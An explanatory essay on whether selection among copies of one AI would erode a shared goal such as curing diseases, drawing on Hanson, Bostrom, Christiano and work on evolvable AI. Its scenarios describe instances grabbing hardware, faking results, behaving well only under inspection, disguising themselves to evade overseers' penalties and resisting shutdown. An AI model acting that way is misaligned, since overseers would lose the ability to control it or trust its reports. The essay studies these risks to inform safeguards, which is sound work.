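# Whether natural selection among AI copies would erode a shared goal

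## When copying turns into evolution

Natural selection changes a population when some members leave more copies than others and the copies resemble their originals. Charles Darwin proposed it to explain plants and animals, but in principle it applies to anything that multiplies with variation. AI systems multiply very easily, since an operator can duplicate a trained model like any other file. If a large population of AI copies descended from one original and worked for one goal, would the copies keep that goal, or would selection among them gradually replace it?

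Suppose a company trains one model, gives it the goal of curing diseases, and runs a billion instances of it. An instance is one running copy of an AI system, with its own context (the text it is working on) and its own memory. Instances finish and new ones start, operators replace the hardware, and this continues for centuries.

The figure of a billion copies is plausible. Epoch AI's report listing, *Economic impact of AI*, includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that OpenAI has already had roughly 10,000 agents work together on a single mathematical problem. The centuries are speculative, but software generations are short. If an instance lasts a week, and operators copy each new instance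 from a running one, a century holds about 5,200 generations. At 25 years per human generation, that is equivalent to 130,000 years of human descent.

### The three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote the standard account of what natural selection needs. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

- Variation: individuals differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
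- Differences in copying: the differing types survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes Lewontin's summary as perhaps the most commonly cited, though he proposes reformulations. In a 1985 version, quoted in the philosophy of biology chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called the three conditions necessary and sufficient. The chapter takes the summary to mean that if the conditions hold somewhere, we should expect evolution there.

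A Darwinian process can occur in any material that supports replication, hereditary variation and selection, according to *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, a search for such processes in neural activity. It does not require genes, cells or life. The paper gives the mammalian immune system as an example within a single body.

Here, a replicator is anything that leaves copies and whose features affect how many copies it leaves. It need not do the copying itself. Viruses depend on a host for all their replication machinery, as Hintze notes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026). Engineers also use selection to improve bus schedules. Hintze would not call a bus schedule alive, because it cannot copy itself, but selection still works on it. So a model that people duplicate because it sells well is as much a replicator as a model that copies itself onto a new server.

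Evolution stops without variation, however large the population. Suppose half of the billion instances run where electricity is cheap and leave ten times as many copies as the other half. If all the instances are identical and every copy is exact, the next generation is identical to the last, except that more of it runs where electricity is cheap. Hintze concludes that no perfect copier can evolve, and applies this to an AI that reproduces by duplicating its own file.

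Evolution needs heritable variation, meaning differences that an instance passes on to its copies. If a garbled message makes one instance misread its goal and work on the wrong thing for a week, but it shuts down without passing on the error, the next generation is unaffected.

Researchers disagree about how close present systems come to meeting all three conditions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, use that term for systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution, and expect such systems may emerge soon. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, welcome the warning but complain that regulators have no reproducible way to tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

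### What a copy carries with it

An AI instance includes more than its model file. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, divides an agent into its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a scaffold of fixed text and code around them. The scaffold includes the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every request) and the code that connects the model to its tools. Long-running agents usually also store memories.

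These outer parts can hold much of an agent's identity. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, whose continuity between sessions lies entirely outside the weights. At every session, software gives the model a document that lists eleven values and the ways each can go wrong, along with relevant records of past sessions. Anyone who edited that document would get an agent with different values on the same weights. Likewise, if the billion instances' goal is stored in a prompt or a memory file, copying the weights perfectly does not protect it.

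| Part | What it holds | How instances come to differ | When copies inherit the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model learned in training | Some instances receive further training | When someone copies the altered file |
| Prompt | Standing instructions, often the goal itself | Operators or other instances rewrite it | When new instances start from the rewritten text |
| Memory | Records of earlier work | Each instance has its own experience | Only when the copy takes the memory along |
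| Tools and code | What the instance can do, and how | Edits, updates and new tools | When the copy runs on the edited code |

Whoever copies an AI decides how much of it to include. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, list the options as the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. They want to know which AI to hold responsible for a harm, so they face the hard problem of whether an agent survives when its weights, prompt and context have all gradually changed. Selection doesn't depend on whether the two versions are the same agent, only on whether the later one inherits its features from the earlier one.

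### Where differences come from

Copying errors are the most familiar source of variation and the easiest to suppress. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers uploads (also called ems), which are software emulations of particular human brains that could be copied like files. He expects error-correcting codes to make copying errors negligible, and suggests checking several times that a new upload is identical to the original before running it.

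Errors do persist when a system reproduces by some means other than file copying. Hintze had small language models write out a program that trained their own successors, so every error in the writing was a mutation. In one lineage, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and all the mutated ones failed to work, because almost any change breaks a computer program. Hintze then added comments to the program, which the computer ignores. An error in the comments changed "ever" to "evs.", and all 20 of that mutant's offspring inherited it.

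Even exact copies become different as they learn. Bostrom makes this point about uploads, which would mature and meet new ideas after being copied. An AI instance might discover that reviewers seldom read past the first page of a report, and record this in its memory. Any copies that start with that memory would inherit the discovery, whereas human children aren't born knowing what their parents learned. Lo and Zhao call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian, after the naturalist who thought animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

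Differences can also come from deliberate redesign. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of Lo and Zhao's examples, AI agents modify their own code, test the variants and keep the changes that work. Bostrom described a similar process in which uploads enhance their abilities or swap mental modules, with combined effects that nobody could fully predict.

Lo and Zhao compared how fast a population adapts by each route after its environment changes. When behaviours are fixed at birth, the population adapts only as individuals who already behave well multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. Inherited learning removes this delay. Agents that generate several variants of themselves and keep the best adapt fastest, if learning works well enough. This is a mathematical result about a simple choice between two actions, so the ranking is more informative than any particular speed.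 It suggests that even a strict check for copying errors guards against only the slowest of the three routes.

### Selection and drift

Fitness is the expected number of lasting copies that a variant leaves, relative to other variants. A variant can spread without leaving lasting copies. In one of Hintze's trials, the chance to reproduce depended only on how quickly a program made copies. A mutant that hardly trained its successors took 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population was gone a generation later.

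Selection is change that happens because some variants have features that lead them to leave more copies than others. When Hintze gave 100 programs equal computing budgets and counted only offspring that worked, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations. Two mutations caused most of this increase. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings and happened to make the model learn its own program better. Both spread without anyone choosing them, because their carriers left more working descendants, and by the end every working program had both.

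Among the billion instances, the equivalent might be a habit of spending less time on checking results and more on requesting new hardware. If copies inherit the habit and extra hardware means extra copies, the habit spreads even if no instance intends it. If operators instead copied only the instances that had done most against disease, selection would favour the goal. Müller and colleagues call it a breeder scenario when people set the criteria and control reproduction, and an ecosystem scenario when success in an open environment determines which systems reproduce. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who is less worried than they are, agrees in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

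Drift is a change in the proportions of variants caused by chance alone. Suppose half of the instances put the date at the top of their reports and half put it at the bottom, and this doesn't affect how many copies they leave. A fire in one data centre could by chance destroy more of one kind, and the survivors would then pass on the uneven proportions. Such accidents nearly cancel out in a population of a billion, but they have a much larger effect when all later instances descend from a handful.

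Random mutation also erodes whatever selection does not maintain. One of Hintze's lineages carried 100 facts that did not affect its reproduction. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated and the model could answer only 84 of the 100 questions. A clause of the shared goal that never affects copying would be exposed to the same erosion.

### Open division and unnoticed change

A deviant lineage is a line of copies that inherit behaviour which helps the line spread at the expense of the shared goal. One way the population can lose its goal is for such a lineage to break away and compete with the other copies for chips and electricity, perhaps by sabotage. In this case, the split is visible to everyone.

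The average goal can also shift while the population still looks united. Bayesian Investor's 2017 blog post *Ems Evolve* describes giving up a millionth of the features one cares about in order to double the rest. Each such trade looks excellent, but after enough of them, little of the original is left. Careless inspectors would allow the same gradual loss if they compared new instances only with their parents and passed any that were at least 99.9% as faithful to the goal. If every generation lost 0.1%, only about 37% of the original fidelity would remain after 1,000 generations, or about 19 years at one week per generation. Random changes would partly offset each other, but selection could push them all in the same direction.

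Tests of single instances may miss such a change because it occurs in the make-up of the population. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) therefore argues for keeping reproductive histories alongside individual tests, to show which inherited variants contribute to later generations. Performance figures can also mislead. In Lo and Zhao's model, agents that judge their own variants by a slightly wrong standard keep scoring better as they settle on the wrong behaviour, and more search only makes them settle on it sooner.

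The goal can also lose its influence without the original kind dying out. Bostrom distinguishes extinction from a steady decline in a kind's share of the population and its wealth, which can happen even if the kind's numbers don't fall. A million instances faithful to the original goal would have little influence among a trillion others.

### Four views

Much of the debate depends on whether anyone could prevent this. A singleton would be in the strongest position to do so. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy from inside or outside and can control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world republic, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even many independent individuals who have all come to hold the same values. In that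 last sense, the billion instances would be a singleton if no rival power existed within reach, but only while they still shared their goal.

Writers have taken four main positions. Some expect selection to divide a population of AI copies, because the variants that spread best may not be the ones that best serve the shared goal. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could control evolution over the long run. Others, including Boudry, think AI systems barely evolve in any dangerous sense while people design them, supervise them and decide which ones to copy. Still others think copies of one original would act as a single agent and deal with any copies that deviated.

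## The case that selection would divide a population of AI copies

The economist Robin Hanson worked out much of this view in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which argued that copying uploads (human minds run as software) would make natural selection on values fast again. Selection is slow among humans because a few centuries hold only about a dozen generations and the world changes faster than inherited dispositions do. An upload copy needs no childhood or training, and it takes on its original's values more exactly than a child takes on a parent's. The population could grow as fast as factories could build computers for it, provided that someone would pay for them.

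Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload. She has no particular wish for more people like herself, but she agrees to a new copy whenever its wages would pay for a life worth living. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, and other lawyers drop out at wages she still accepts. Wages end up near the lowest that any uploaded contract lawyer will work for, and a large share of contract lawyers are copies of her because her minimum was lower than anyone else's.

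Hanson expects selection to favour whatever values bring a line of copies the greatest long-term return, including returns on new skills and leisure, and to remove spending that adds nothing to productivity. Uploads who make copies because they like having them around become numerous for a while but eventually lose both wealth and numbers. Those who are reluctant to copy themselves lose too. Selection would also favour a relaxed attitude to death. A copy made for a risky venture will probably run out of money and lose its computer. An upload who thinks of this as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much will take more such risks, and some will succeed.

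In this account, selection is fast largely because the first uploads would be different people, and the few with the most extreme values would soon outnumber the rest. After that, Hanson writes, values could evolve only as fast as they drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. A population copied from a single original begins at this slower stage. Hanson still expects copies to diverge, because a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different from the others, including in its values.

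### How a self-spreading goal takes over

The same process can occur among the billion instances working to cure diseases. Suppose the operators have hardware for exactly a billion instances and start each new one by copying a running instance, including its memory.

1. One instance notes in its memory that projects go better when it asks for extra hardware early. It believes that this helps to cure diseases, and it may be right.
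2. Its copies start with the note, so they also ask early.
3. The operators grant some of these requests, and the line leaves 1% more copies per generation than the others do.
4. Because the total is fixed, the other lines shrink. After 1,000 generations, the line has grown about 21,000-fold relative to the rest.
5. A later member of the line stops checking whether the extra hardware does any good. This saves time, which it spends on further requests, and its own copies spread faster still.

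The population in this scenario changes even though no instance wants to spread. Each new copy carries the notes that led to its creation, so those notes become more common, while notes that lead to fewer copies disappear along with the instances that held them. If this continues for long enough, instances will reliably ask for hardware and do research only when it doesn't interfere with that.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, gave the argument a mathematical form. The paper models settlers spreading from star to star. A seed (a craft with everything needed to found a colony) lands at a star, the colony grows, and it launches new seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems, so whoever arrives first keeps them. If a colony launches N seeds, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, then the colony leaves G = N/A successors. If the seeds travel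 a distance x and a generation takes a time T, the line advances at an average speed of x/T. At the very front, Hanson shows, the settlers must be those with

maximum x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

Suppose colonies at the front leave more than one successor each. Some colony could then launch its seeds a little earlier, or send them a little further, and still replace itself. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. They could then do the same, and the process stops only when no line can go any faster without dying out. By then each colony leaves one successor on average, however many seeds it launches, and has nothing to spare for anything but speed.

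This result could occur even if nobody wanted to win. Hanson (2008) remarks in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that a settler might think winning takes too much sacrifice and be happy to lose, but we would still find the faster settlers further out. The result depends on dispositions that stay stable from parent to offspring, enough variation among them, enough generations, and settlers beyond any central control. Hanson claimed only that there was at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

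The effect of selection depends heavily on the number of generations. *Space races*, a study of rapid settlement, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops and so pass through many generations, which gives selection time to work. Settlers who crossed huge distances in one flight would pass through few generations. Software that replaces itself every week is much more like Hanson's settlers.

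### Whether a single mind would be exempt

In July 1998 a correspondent on a mailing list objected to Hanson's paper, arguing that selection applies to populations but a superintelligence might be one entity in full control of its own motivations. In his reply, *Re: The Singularity* (1998), Hanson was puzzled by the idea of a great "singular" being "with no replication or mutation in any parts", and asked whether it would use modules to deal with complexity. He had assumed only that some parts of our descendants do expand and that the parts vary in their strategies, not that our descendants want to expand. He also argued that control over motivations doesn't prevent selection, since human cultures have chosen what to teach their young for thousands of years and selection has still had a large effect on which cultures exist today.

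The billion instances are a good example of what Hanson had in mind, since they might describe themselves as one mind even though each runs separately and leaves its own copies. His question shows that unity of purpose doesn't exempt a system from selection, but not that every complex mind is exposed to it. An ordinary computer program can have thousands of modules, none of which multiplies at another's expense.

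Hanson later extended the claim to almost any social arrangement in *On Evolved Values* (Hanson, 2021). He argues that if a world government decided who may reproduce, selection would favour those who gained influence over it. If whole communities or work teams reproduced as units, selection would favour teams that value reproducing themselves and their parts. He predicts that our descendants, biological or artificial, will eventually know explicitly that they value having more descendants, because an explicit aim is easier to apply in unfamiliar surroundings than a collection of inherited habits. He sees no way to avoid this except stopping evolution altogether, which he doesn't think would be worth it.

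Hanson weakens the prediction in a note he added the same day. He concedes that there may be many stable outcomes, and that in some of them the behaviour that maximises reproduction also serves another set of values. For example, operators might copy only the instances that do the most to fight disease. Hanson doubts that anyone could maintain such conditions for long.

### The difference from instrumental convergence

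Many writers expect advanced AI systems to seek survival and resources for another reason, called instrumental convergence. They argue that both would help an agent achieve almost any goal. *Instrumental succession* points out that the usual argument, due to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, assumes an agent that already has a fixed goal or some disposition to preserve itself. The paper mentions natural selection as a separate possible source of the same behaviour.

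Instrumental convergence concerns a single agent's reasoning and leaves its goal unchanged, whereas selection requires a population but no reasoning, and can replace the goal. The two also lead to different behaviour when survival no longer serves the goal. Suppose an instance discovers that a specialised drug-design program would cure more people if it ran on the instance's hardware. If the instance values its own survival only as a means to cures, it shuts down so the program can use the hardware. Lines that often do this leave fewer copies, so after a long period of selection, few instances should be willing to shut down.

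### Evolvable AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the argument to AI systems in 2023. He expected competition between companies and between armed forces to determine which AI agents people copy, and expected the successful agents to be selfish. He called behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than an agent told not to break it. The first agent will do better whenever an undetected crime would be profitable, so businesses that care mainly about results will end up with more agents like it.

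Hendrycks supported this with illustrative stories and parallels from biology, and he wrote mainly about the varied products of rival firms. Copies of one model in one organisation start with much less variety. The same pressure could still appear among them if managers gave them different instructions and made more copies of whichever got the best results. *The Selfish Machine* disputes how far natural selection describes AI development, but agrees that superintelligent systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

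In April 2026 PNAS published the paper on evolvable AI by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. Its conditions, as Rana and Singh list them, are close to Lewontin's. Reproduction is meant broadly. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a version of an AI system can succeed by being reused, fine-tuned, deployed, copied or recombined with others.

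The breeder scenario, in which people control the copying, already exists. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, notes that the paper's examples include methods that improve system prompts, user prompts and whole models through repeated variation and selection. In the ecosystem scenario, Müller and colleagues expect cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation. They say selfish replication reliably produces these even in very simple systems, drawing on biology and decades of experiments with digital organisms.

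Among the billion instances, a cheat might report experiments that it never ran, and a parasite might have its copies started on hardware that other instances had earned. A deceptive instance might behave well only during inspections, and a manipulative one might persuade operators that a project needs more staff. None of this requires great intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which is very simple but has evolved to manipulate its mammalian hosts.

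The researchers don't regard the breeder scenario as safe either. They argue that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose each of the billion instances may leave one successor, and inspectors catch nearly every attempt to leave two. An instance that evades them by luck changes little. But if it evades them because of something its copies inherit, such as a way of disguising its requests, its copies evade them too and multiply faster than every line that obeys the rule.

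Breeding for ability may make this worse. AI developers select for intelligence, which affects a system's ability to outwit them. Farmers have bred animals for thousands of years without making them harder to control, because traits like milk yield have no such effect. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders must judge complex AI systems by their behaviour in tests, which can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. In response to Boudry's complaint that they overstate how near the danger is, they argue that the stakes are high enough to justify acting before anyone can settle the timing.

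The breeder half of this argument is more relevant to a population that begins with one goal. It applies if the operators copy the best performers, measure performance imperfectly, and prevent most but not all unauthorised copying, even if nobody releases the billion instances into the wild. The antibiotic comparison can't show how strong the effect would be, because bacteria become resistant through enormous numbers of random mutations, whereas the supply of inherited differences among AI copies depends on how people make them.

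### Would loyal copies spread just as fast?

The argument so far assumes that instances that aim to spread leave more copies than instances with other aims. That isn't obvious, because an agent with any long-term goal can copy itself just as eagerly to serve that goal. If instances that aim to cure diseases foresee that another line will seize the hardware and do nothing for patients, they have a strong reason to seize it first. Selection would then favor neither goal over the other. Instrumental convergence is often cited as a reason to fear AI, but in this case it is a reason to expect that a shared goal could survive.

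Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, makes this case in general terms. He argues that evolution appears to favour self-interest because animals act on short-range drives instead of working backwards from distant outcomes, so only those whose drives happen to make them multiply do so. People do plan ahead, but their children are very inexact copies of them. A charitable foundation has a similar problem, because it can grow only by hiring, and new staff gradually pull its values back towards those of the hiring pool. Agents that planned well and copied themselves exactly would have neither weakness. Christiano expects selection among them to favour patience, whatever their other goals, since those who care most about the distant future invest the most in influencing it.

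The same reply applies to Hanson's frontier. A seed already has to carry an enormous store of technical knowledge, so a few extra lines of instructions for its descendants to follow once there is nothing left to settle would hardly slow it down. The settlers could race as hard as anyone and pursue their real aims afterwards. Hanson accepts much of this. In his 2008 account, competition at the front selects only weakly against settlers who leave a few colonists behind for other purposes. Those colonists could then fill the regions behind the front, so what happens there would depend on aims that the race had barely changed.

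The reply is strong when serving the goal costs almost nothing while the competition lasts, and weak when it costs a lot. Take two lines that differ in only one respect. The first spends a fraction c of its resources on the shared goal in every generation, and the second puts everything into copying. If copies are proportional to resources, then after n generations the first line's numbers relative to the second's have fallen to (1 − c)ⁿ of the starting ratio. With one generation a week, this gives:

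| Spent on the goal each generation | Ratio left after a year | Ratio left after a century |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.4% | Practically nothing |
| One thousandth | 95% | 0.6% |
| One millionth | More than 99.99% | 99.5% |

A seed that carries a few unused instructions belongs in the bottom row. Medical research belongs near the top, because patients are ill now and the work takes a great deal of computing. The loyal line could postpone the research and match its rival copy for copy, but it would cure nobody until it resumed, so postponing serves the goal only if the competition ends. The race to claim stars ends when the last reachable star has an owner, but competition for hardware has no natural end in a data centre that replaces its instances every week.

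While loyal instances postpone acting on the goal and behave exactly like disloyal ones, selection neither works against the goal nor maintains it. Unless the goal is copied exactly, it could decay over thousands of generations, like the unused facts in Hintze's programs. Christiano's argument therefore depends on reliable inheritance as well as foresight, and it applies poorly to instances that rewrite their own instructions or act mostly from trained habit.

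A further difficulty applies only to copies of a single original. Christiano's agents treat agents with different values as competitors, but an instance loyal to a shared goal has no reason to compete with others that share it, because it doesn't matter which of them does the work. If another instance says it could make better use of some hardware, the loyal instance hands it over. This is efficient as long as every instance is loyal, but a deviant line can make the same request and keep what it gets. Loyal instances can refuse it hardware or join forces to stop it once they recognise it, but until then they lose hardware each time they grant its requests.

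## The case that one coordinating power could stop evolution

Loyal instances would lose less ground to deviant ones if someone could identify the deviant lines and limit their copying. Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that such control can work, but that in the long run only a power with no rivals can maintain it. He was replying to the optimistic view that evolution will keep moving in good directions because it has produced minds and rising prosperity so far.

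Bostrom describes two ways that competition among uploads might end badly. In the first, uploads hire specialised software modules for arithmetic, then for language, then for decisions about their own lives, because the modules work better. Uploads who insist on doing everything themselves lose out to more efficient competitors. This could end in a rich and highly intelligent society that contains nobody conscious. In the second, the workers stay conscious, but humour, love and play disappear because non-stop drudgery produces more. Bostrom calls agents who keep the things that make life worthwhile "eudaemonic", and asks how they could survive such competition.

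His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Unregulated competition may favour agents that lack what makes life worthwhile. Bostrom doesn't claim that it will, only that we have no strong reason to rule it out.
2. If it does, those agents will displace the eudaemonic ones, even if they start as a small minority.
3. Only two remedies exist: keep such agents from arising, or change the conditions so that eudaemonic agents leave the most copies.
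4. Keeping them from arising can't be enough on its own.
5. So someone must change the conditions.
6. A power that does this while it has rivals will fall behind them, unless the change also makes it more productive.
7. So only a singleton could do it for long.

Bostrom would still consider it a disaster if eudaemonic agents survived as a shrinking share of the population, because their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. He is concerned with worthwhile lives rather than a shared goal, but his reasoning applies to anything valuable that leaves its carriers with fewer copies.

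### Why prevention is not enough

Bostrom thinks copying errors are easy to prevent, but he calls prevention a "non-starter" as a complete solution, partly because learning, enhancement and recombined modules would keep producing new variants even without copying errors.

The same could happen among the billion instances. Suppose one installs a planning module written for logistics and a negotiation module written for purchasing. Each is harmless alone, but together they make the instance extremely good at talking operators into giving it hardware. Comparing its files with the original before the instance started would have revealed nothing wrong. To rule out such surprises, the overseers might have to ban upgrades and experiments, and Bostrom doesn't want the static society that would result.

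His other reason is that the population already includes people who would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves and gladly give up leisure to make more. Perfect copying would preserve those preferences. This applies much less to copies of a single original. If the original has the intended goal, no instance starts out with a rival one, so prevention has a better chance among the billion instances than among uploaded humans. It would still have to work despite everything the instances learn afterwards.

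Bostrom suggests a partial safeguard, which he calls a safety pact. Before an upload modifies itself, it makes a copy and gives the copy authority to reverse the changes within a set period. An instance could do the same before accepting a new module. The copy would catch a sudden change of character, but if each overseer is a copy of the latest version, the overseers could miss a slow change over many generations.

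### Changing what earns copies

Bostrom's preferred remedy is to change the fitness function, the relation between an agent's features and the number of lasting copies it leaves. Laws and institutions already affect this relation in any society. He would arrange them so that eudaemonic agents do best in at least some niches. Other agents could keep the remaining niches, since many of these agents would be harmless or useful. Robots without feelings might even increase the wealth available to everyone else.

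A ban on outsourcing would be simple but inefficient, because hired modules do many jobs best. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues only where it is most valuable. He would ban only the most dangerous types of agent outright.

Suppose a deviant type among the billion instances leaves 1.05 copies for every copy that a loyal instance leaves. An overseer can tax it by cancelling a fraction *t* of its copies. The advantage disappears when

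1.05 × (1 − *t*) = 1, so *t* = 1 − 1/1.05 ≈ 4.76%.

With one generation a week, small differences in the rate matter a great deal:

| Share of deviant copies cancelled | Deviant copies per loyal copy | Ratio of deviant to loyal instances after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 12.6 times the starting ratio |
| 4% | 1.008 | 1.5 times |
| 4.76% | 1 | Unchanged |
| 10% | 0.945 | About one twentieth |

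A subsidy that gives loyal instances 5% more copies would have the same effect as the 4.76% tax. Either measure changes the outcome only while it is in force.

The overseer also has to recognise the deviants. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses such a penalty in a model where AI systems that help humans give up some of their own reproduction. With perfect recognition, helpful systems win whenever the penalty exceeds that loss, so the threshold in the example is again 4.76%. If the overseer misjudges 10% of instances of each type, some deviants escape the penalty and some loyal instances incur it, and the threshold rises to about 5.9%.

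Mistakes also put an upper limit on the tax rate. Suppose deviants can disguise themselves perfectly, but doing so reduces their copies by 6%. A disguised deviant then leaves 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987 copies and is never taxed. Loyal instances are still taxed by mistake one time in ten, so at any rate above 13% they do worse than the disguised deviants. The tax then protects the goal only between about 5.9% and 13%. If disguise reduced copies by only 5%, no rate would protect the goal. In Lo and Zhao's own illustration, the reductions are 10% for helping, 15% for disguise and 20% for escape from human control. With 10% errors, genuine compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. An overseer who raises the penalty after finding deviants may therefore end up with better-disguised ones.

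Rewards have a similar weakness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) finds that if usefulness and deception both add to reproductive success, selection produces both. It suggests basing reproduction on a well-defined computational task, without human judgement. Predicting how a molecule folds might qualify, but curing diseases as a whole does not. An overseer who rewards only the measurable part of that work will get more of that part.

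*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) illustrates the danger with an anecdote about colonial Delhi, where the government paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras to collect it. When the government cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. If operators made extra copies of an AI for each drug it got approved, they might likewise breed lines that are good at getting trivial drugs approved, and those lines would remain after the operators dropped the rule.

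### Why a power with rivals would fall behind

Bostrom doubts that loyal agents could do without a tax and support what they value with their own resources. More productive agents might rob them, either openly or by persuading governments to pass favourable laws. Their own values might change over time. And if a million agents all want something to survive, each can leave the others to support it. This last problem wouldn't arise among instances that really share one goal, because none of them gains by holding back resources that the goal needs, but the other two problems would.

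Now suppose that two companies each run half of the billion instances. The first taxes lines that grab hardware and treats patients who can't pay, so its computing capacity grows by only 8% a year. The second does neither and grows by 10%. After a century, the first company is about 2,200 times its original size, but the second is more than six times as large as the first, whose share of the total has fallen from half to about 14%. The first company's tax may have worked perfectly on its own instances the whole time, but selection has re-emerged at the level of companies.

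The loss could come sooner than the growth rates imply. Bostrom points out that a power that foresees being outcompeted may cut back on what it values before any rival forces it to. The first company might stop treating poor patients in its second year.

The rise of farming may be a historical example of selection that no single group could stop. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. Farming societies therefore tended to win fights over territory, and hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. No band could have prevented this by continuing to hunt and gather.

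Modern states can survive despite inefficient policies. Assadi points out that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. He suspects this freedom is temporary. Technology now changes too quickly for the best institutions at any one stage to spread everywhere, and incomes are far above subsistence. If progress slowed and populations grew, competition could become as severe as it was before the industrial revolution.

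Bostrom allows one exception, for measures that also maximise a power's productivity, and this exception is important for AI copies. If a deviant line of copies fabricates experimental results, its company's drugs fail and customers go elsewhere, so competition rewards whichever company removes such lines fastest. Biologists call the equivalent process group selection, and Darwin described it in tribes whose members sacrifice themselves for one another and so defeat other tribes. Rivalry between companies would therefore support action against fraud and idleness. It would discourage only rules that protect the shared goal but reduce output, such as a rule that keeps instances working on unprofitable diseases.

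### Does it have to be a single power?

Assadi names three conditions that could each, in principle, stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, and a strong advantage for defenders. His example of coordination is the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day, and enforced these rules themselves.

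Bostrom could accept much of this, because his idea of a singleton is broad enough to include a stable alliance of leading powers. He adds in *What is a Singleton?* that one could even arise from a moral code whose followers give each other preferential treatment. Once enough agents followed the code and could detect violations, the rest would benefit from joining. The billion instances could adopt such a code by trading hardware only with instances that keep to the shared goal. This kind of singleton needs no central authority, and its members could pursue very different projects. A superintelligent machine in the same role might enforce a few background rules and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

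Commenters on the 2008 blog post *singletons rule ok* disagreed about such a code. One argued that agents shaped by competition won't punish violators if doing so leaves them worse off. Another replied that punishers could gain by seizing the violator's resources, and added that if a shared code counts as a singleton, we already live in one. This last point has some force, because if any arrangement that reliably ends competition between powers counts as a singleton, the claim that only a singleton can end it is close to true by definition. The substantive part of Bostrom's claim is that control must extend to every serious competitor, whatever form it takes.

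An advantage for defenders is a more serious challenge, because it requires no agreement. If attackers could never take the first company's data centres, it could go on treating poor patients forever, however large its rival became. But its share of all computing would continue to shrink, and the rival would claim most new resources. Strong defences are therefore enough for a company that wants to cure the patients in its own city, but not for one that wants to influence what happens everywhere.

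### Selection inside a power without rivals

A singleton can give up some productivity because it has no competitors that could overtake it. But selection would continue among its members. If the billion instances ran the world together, a line that left 1.05 copies for every loyal one would spread just as it would inside a company. Bostrom accepts this and says a singleton would have to regulate its internal affairs to prevent any challenge to its constitution, probably through the same taxes and bans. Assadi similarly says only that a world government would make it possible to avoid a future shaped by competition.

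A singleton without rivals can therefore control evolution only if it can also enforce its rules on its own members indefinitely. The inspectors may be a weak point. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who check which AI systems are helpful bear the burden themselves, while everyone shares the benefit, so selection removes the people who check. If checking brings them some private advantage, it can survive, but only if enough people already do it. When the inspectors are themselves AI instances, inspection takes time away from whatever earns them copies. The singleton could reward inspectors with extra copies, but then it would have to judge which of them inspect honestly.

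A singleton also lacks a safeguard that rivals provide. Bostrom notes that when a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, intervene or serve as a model for reform. The company whose instances faked their experiments would discover the problem when it lost its customers, but a singleton with the same problem might never find out. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce this danger by deliberately maintaining a variety of societies within itself.

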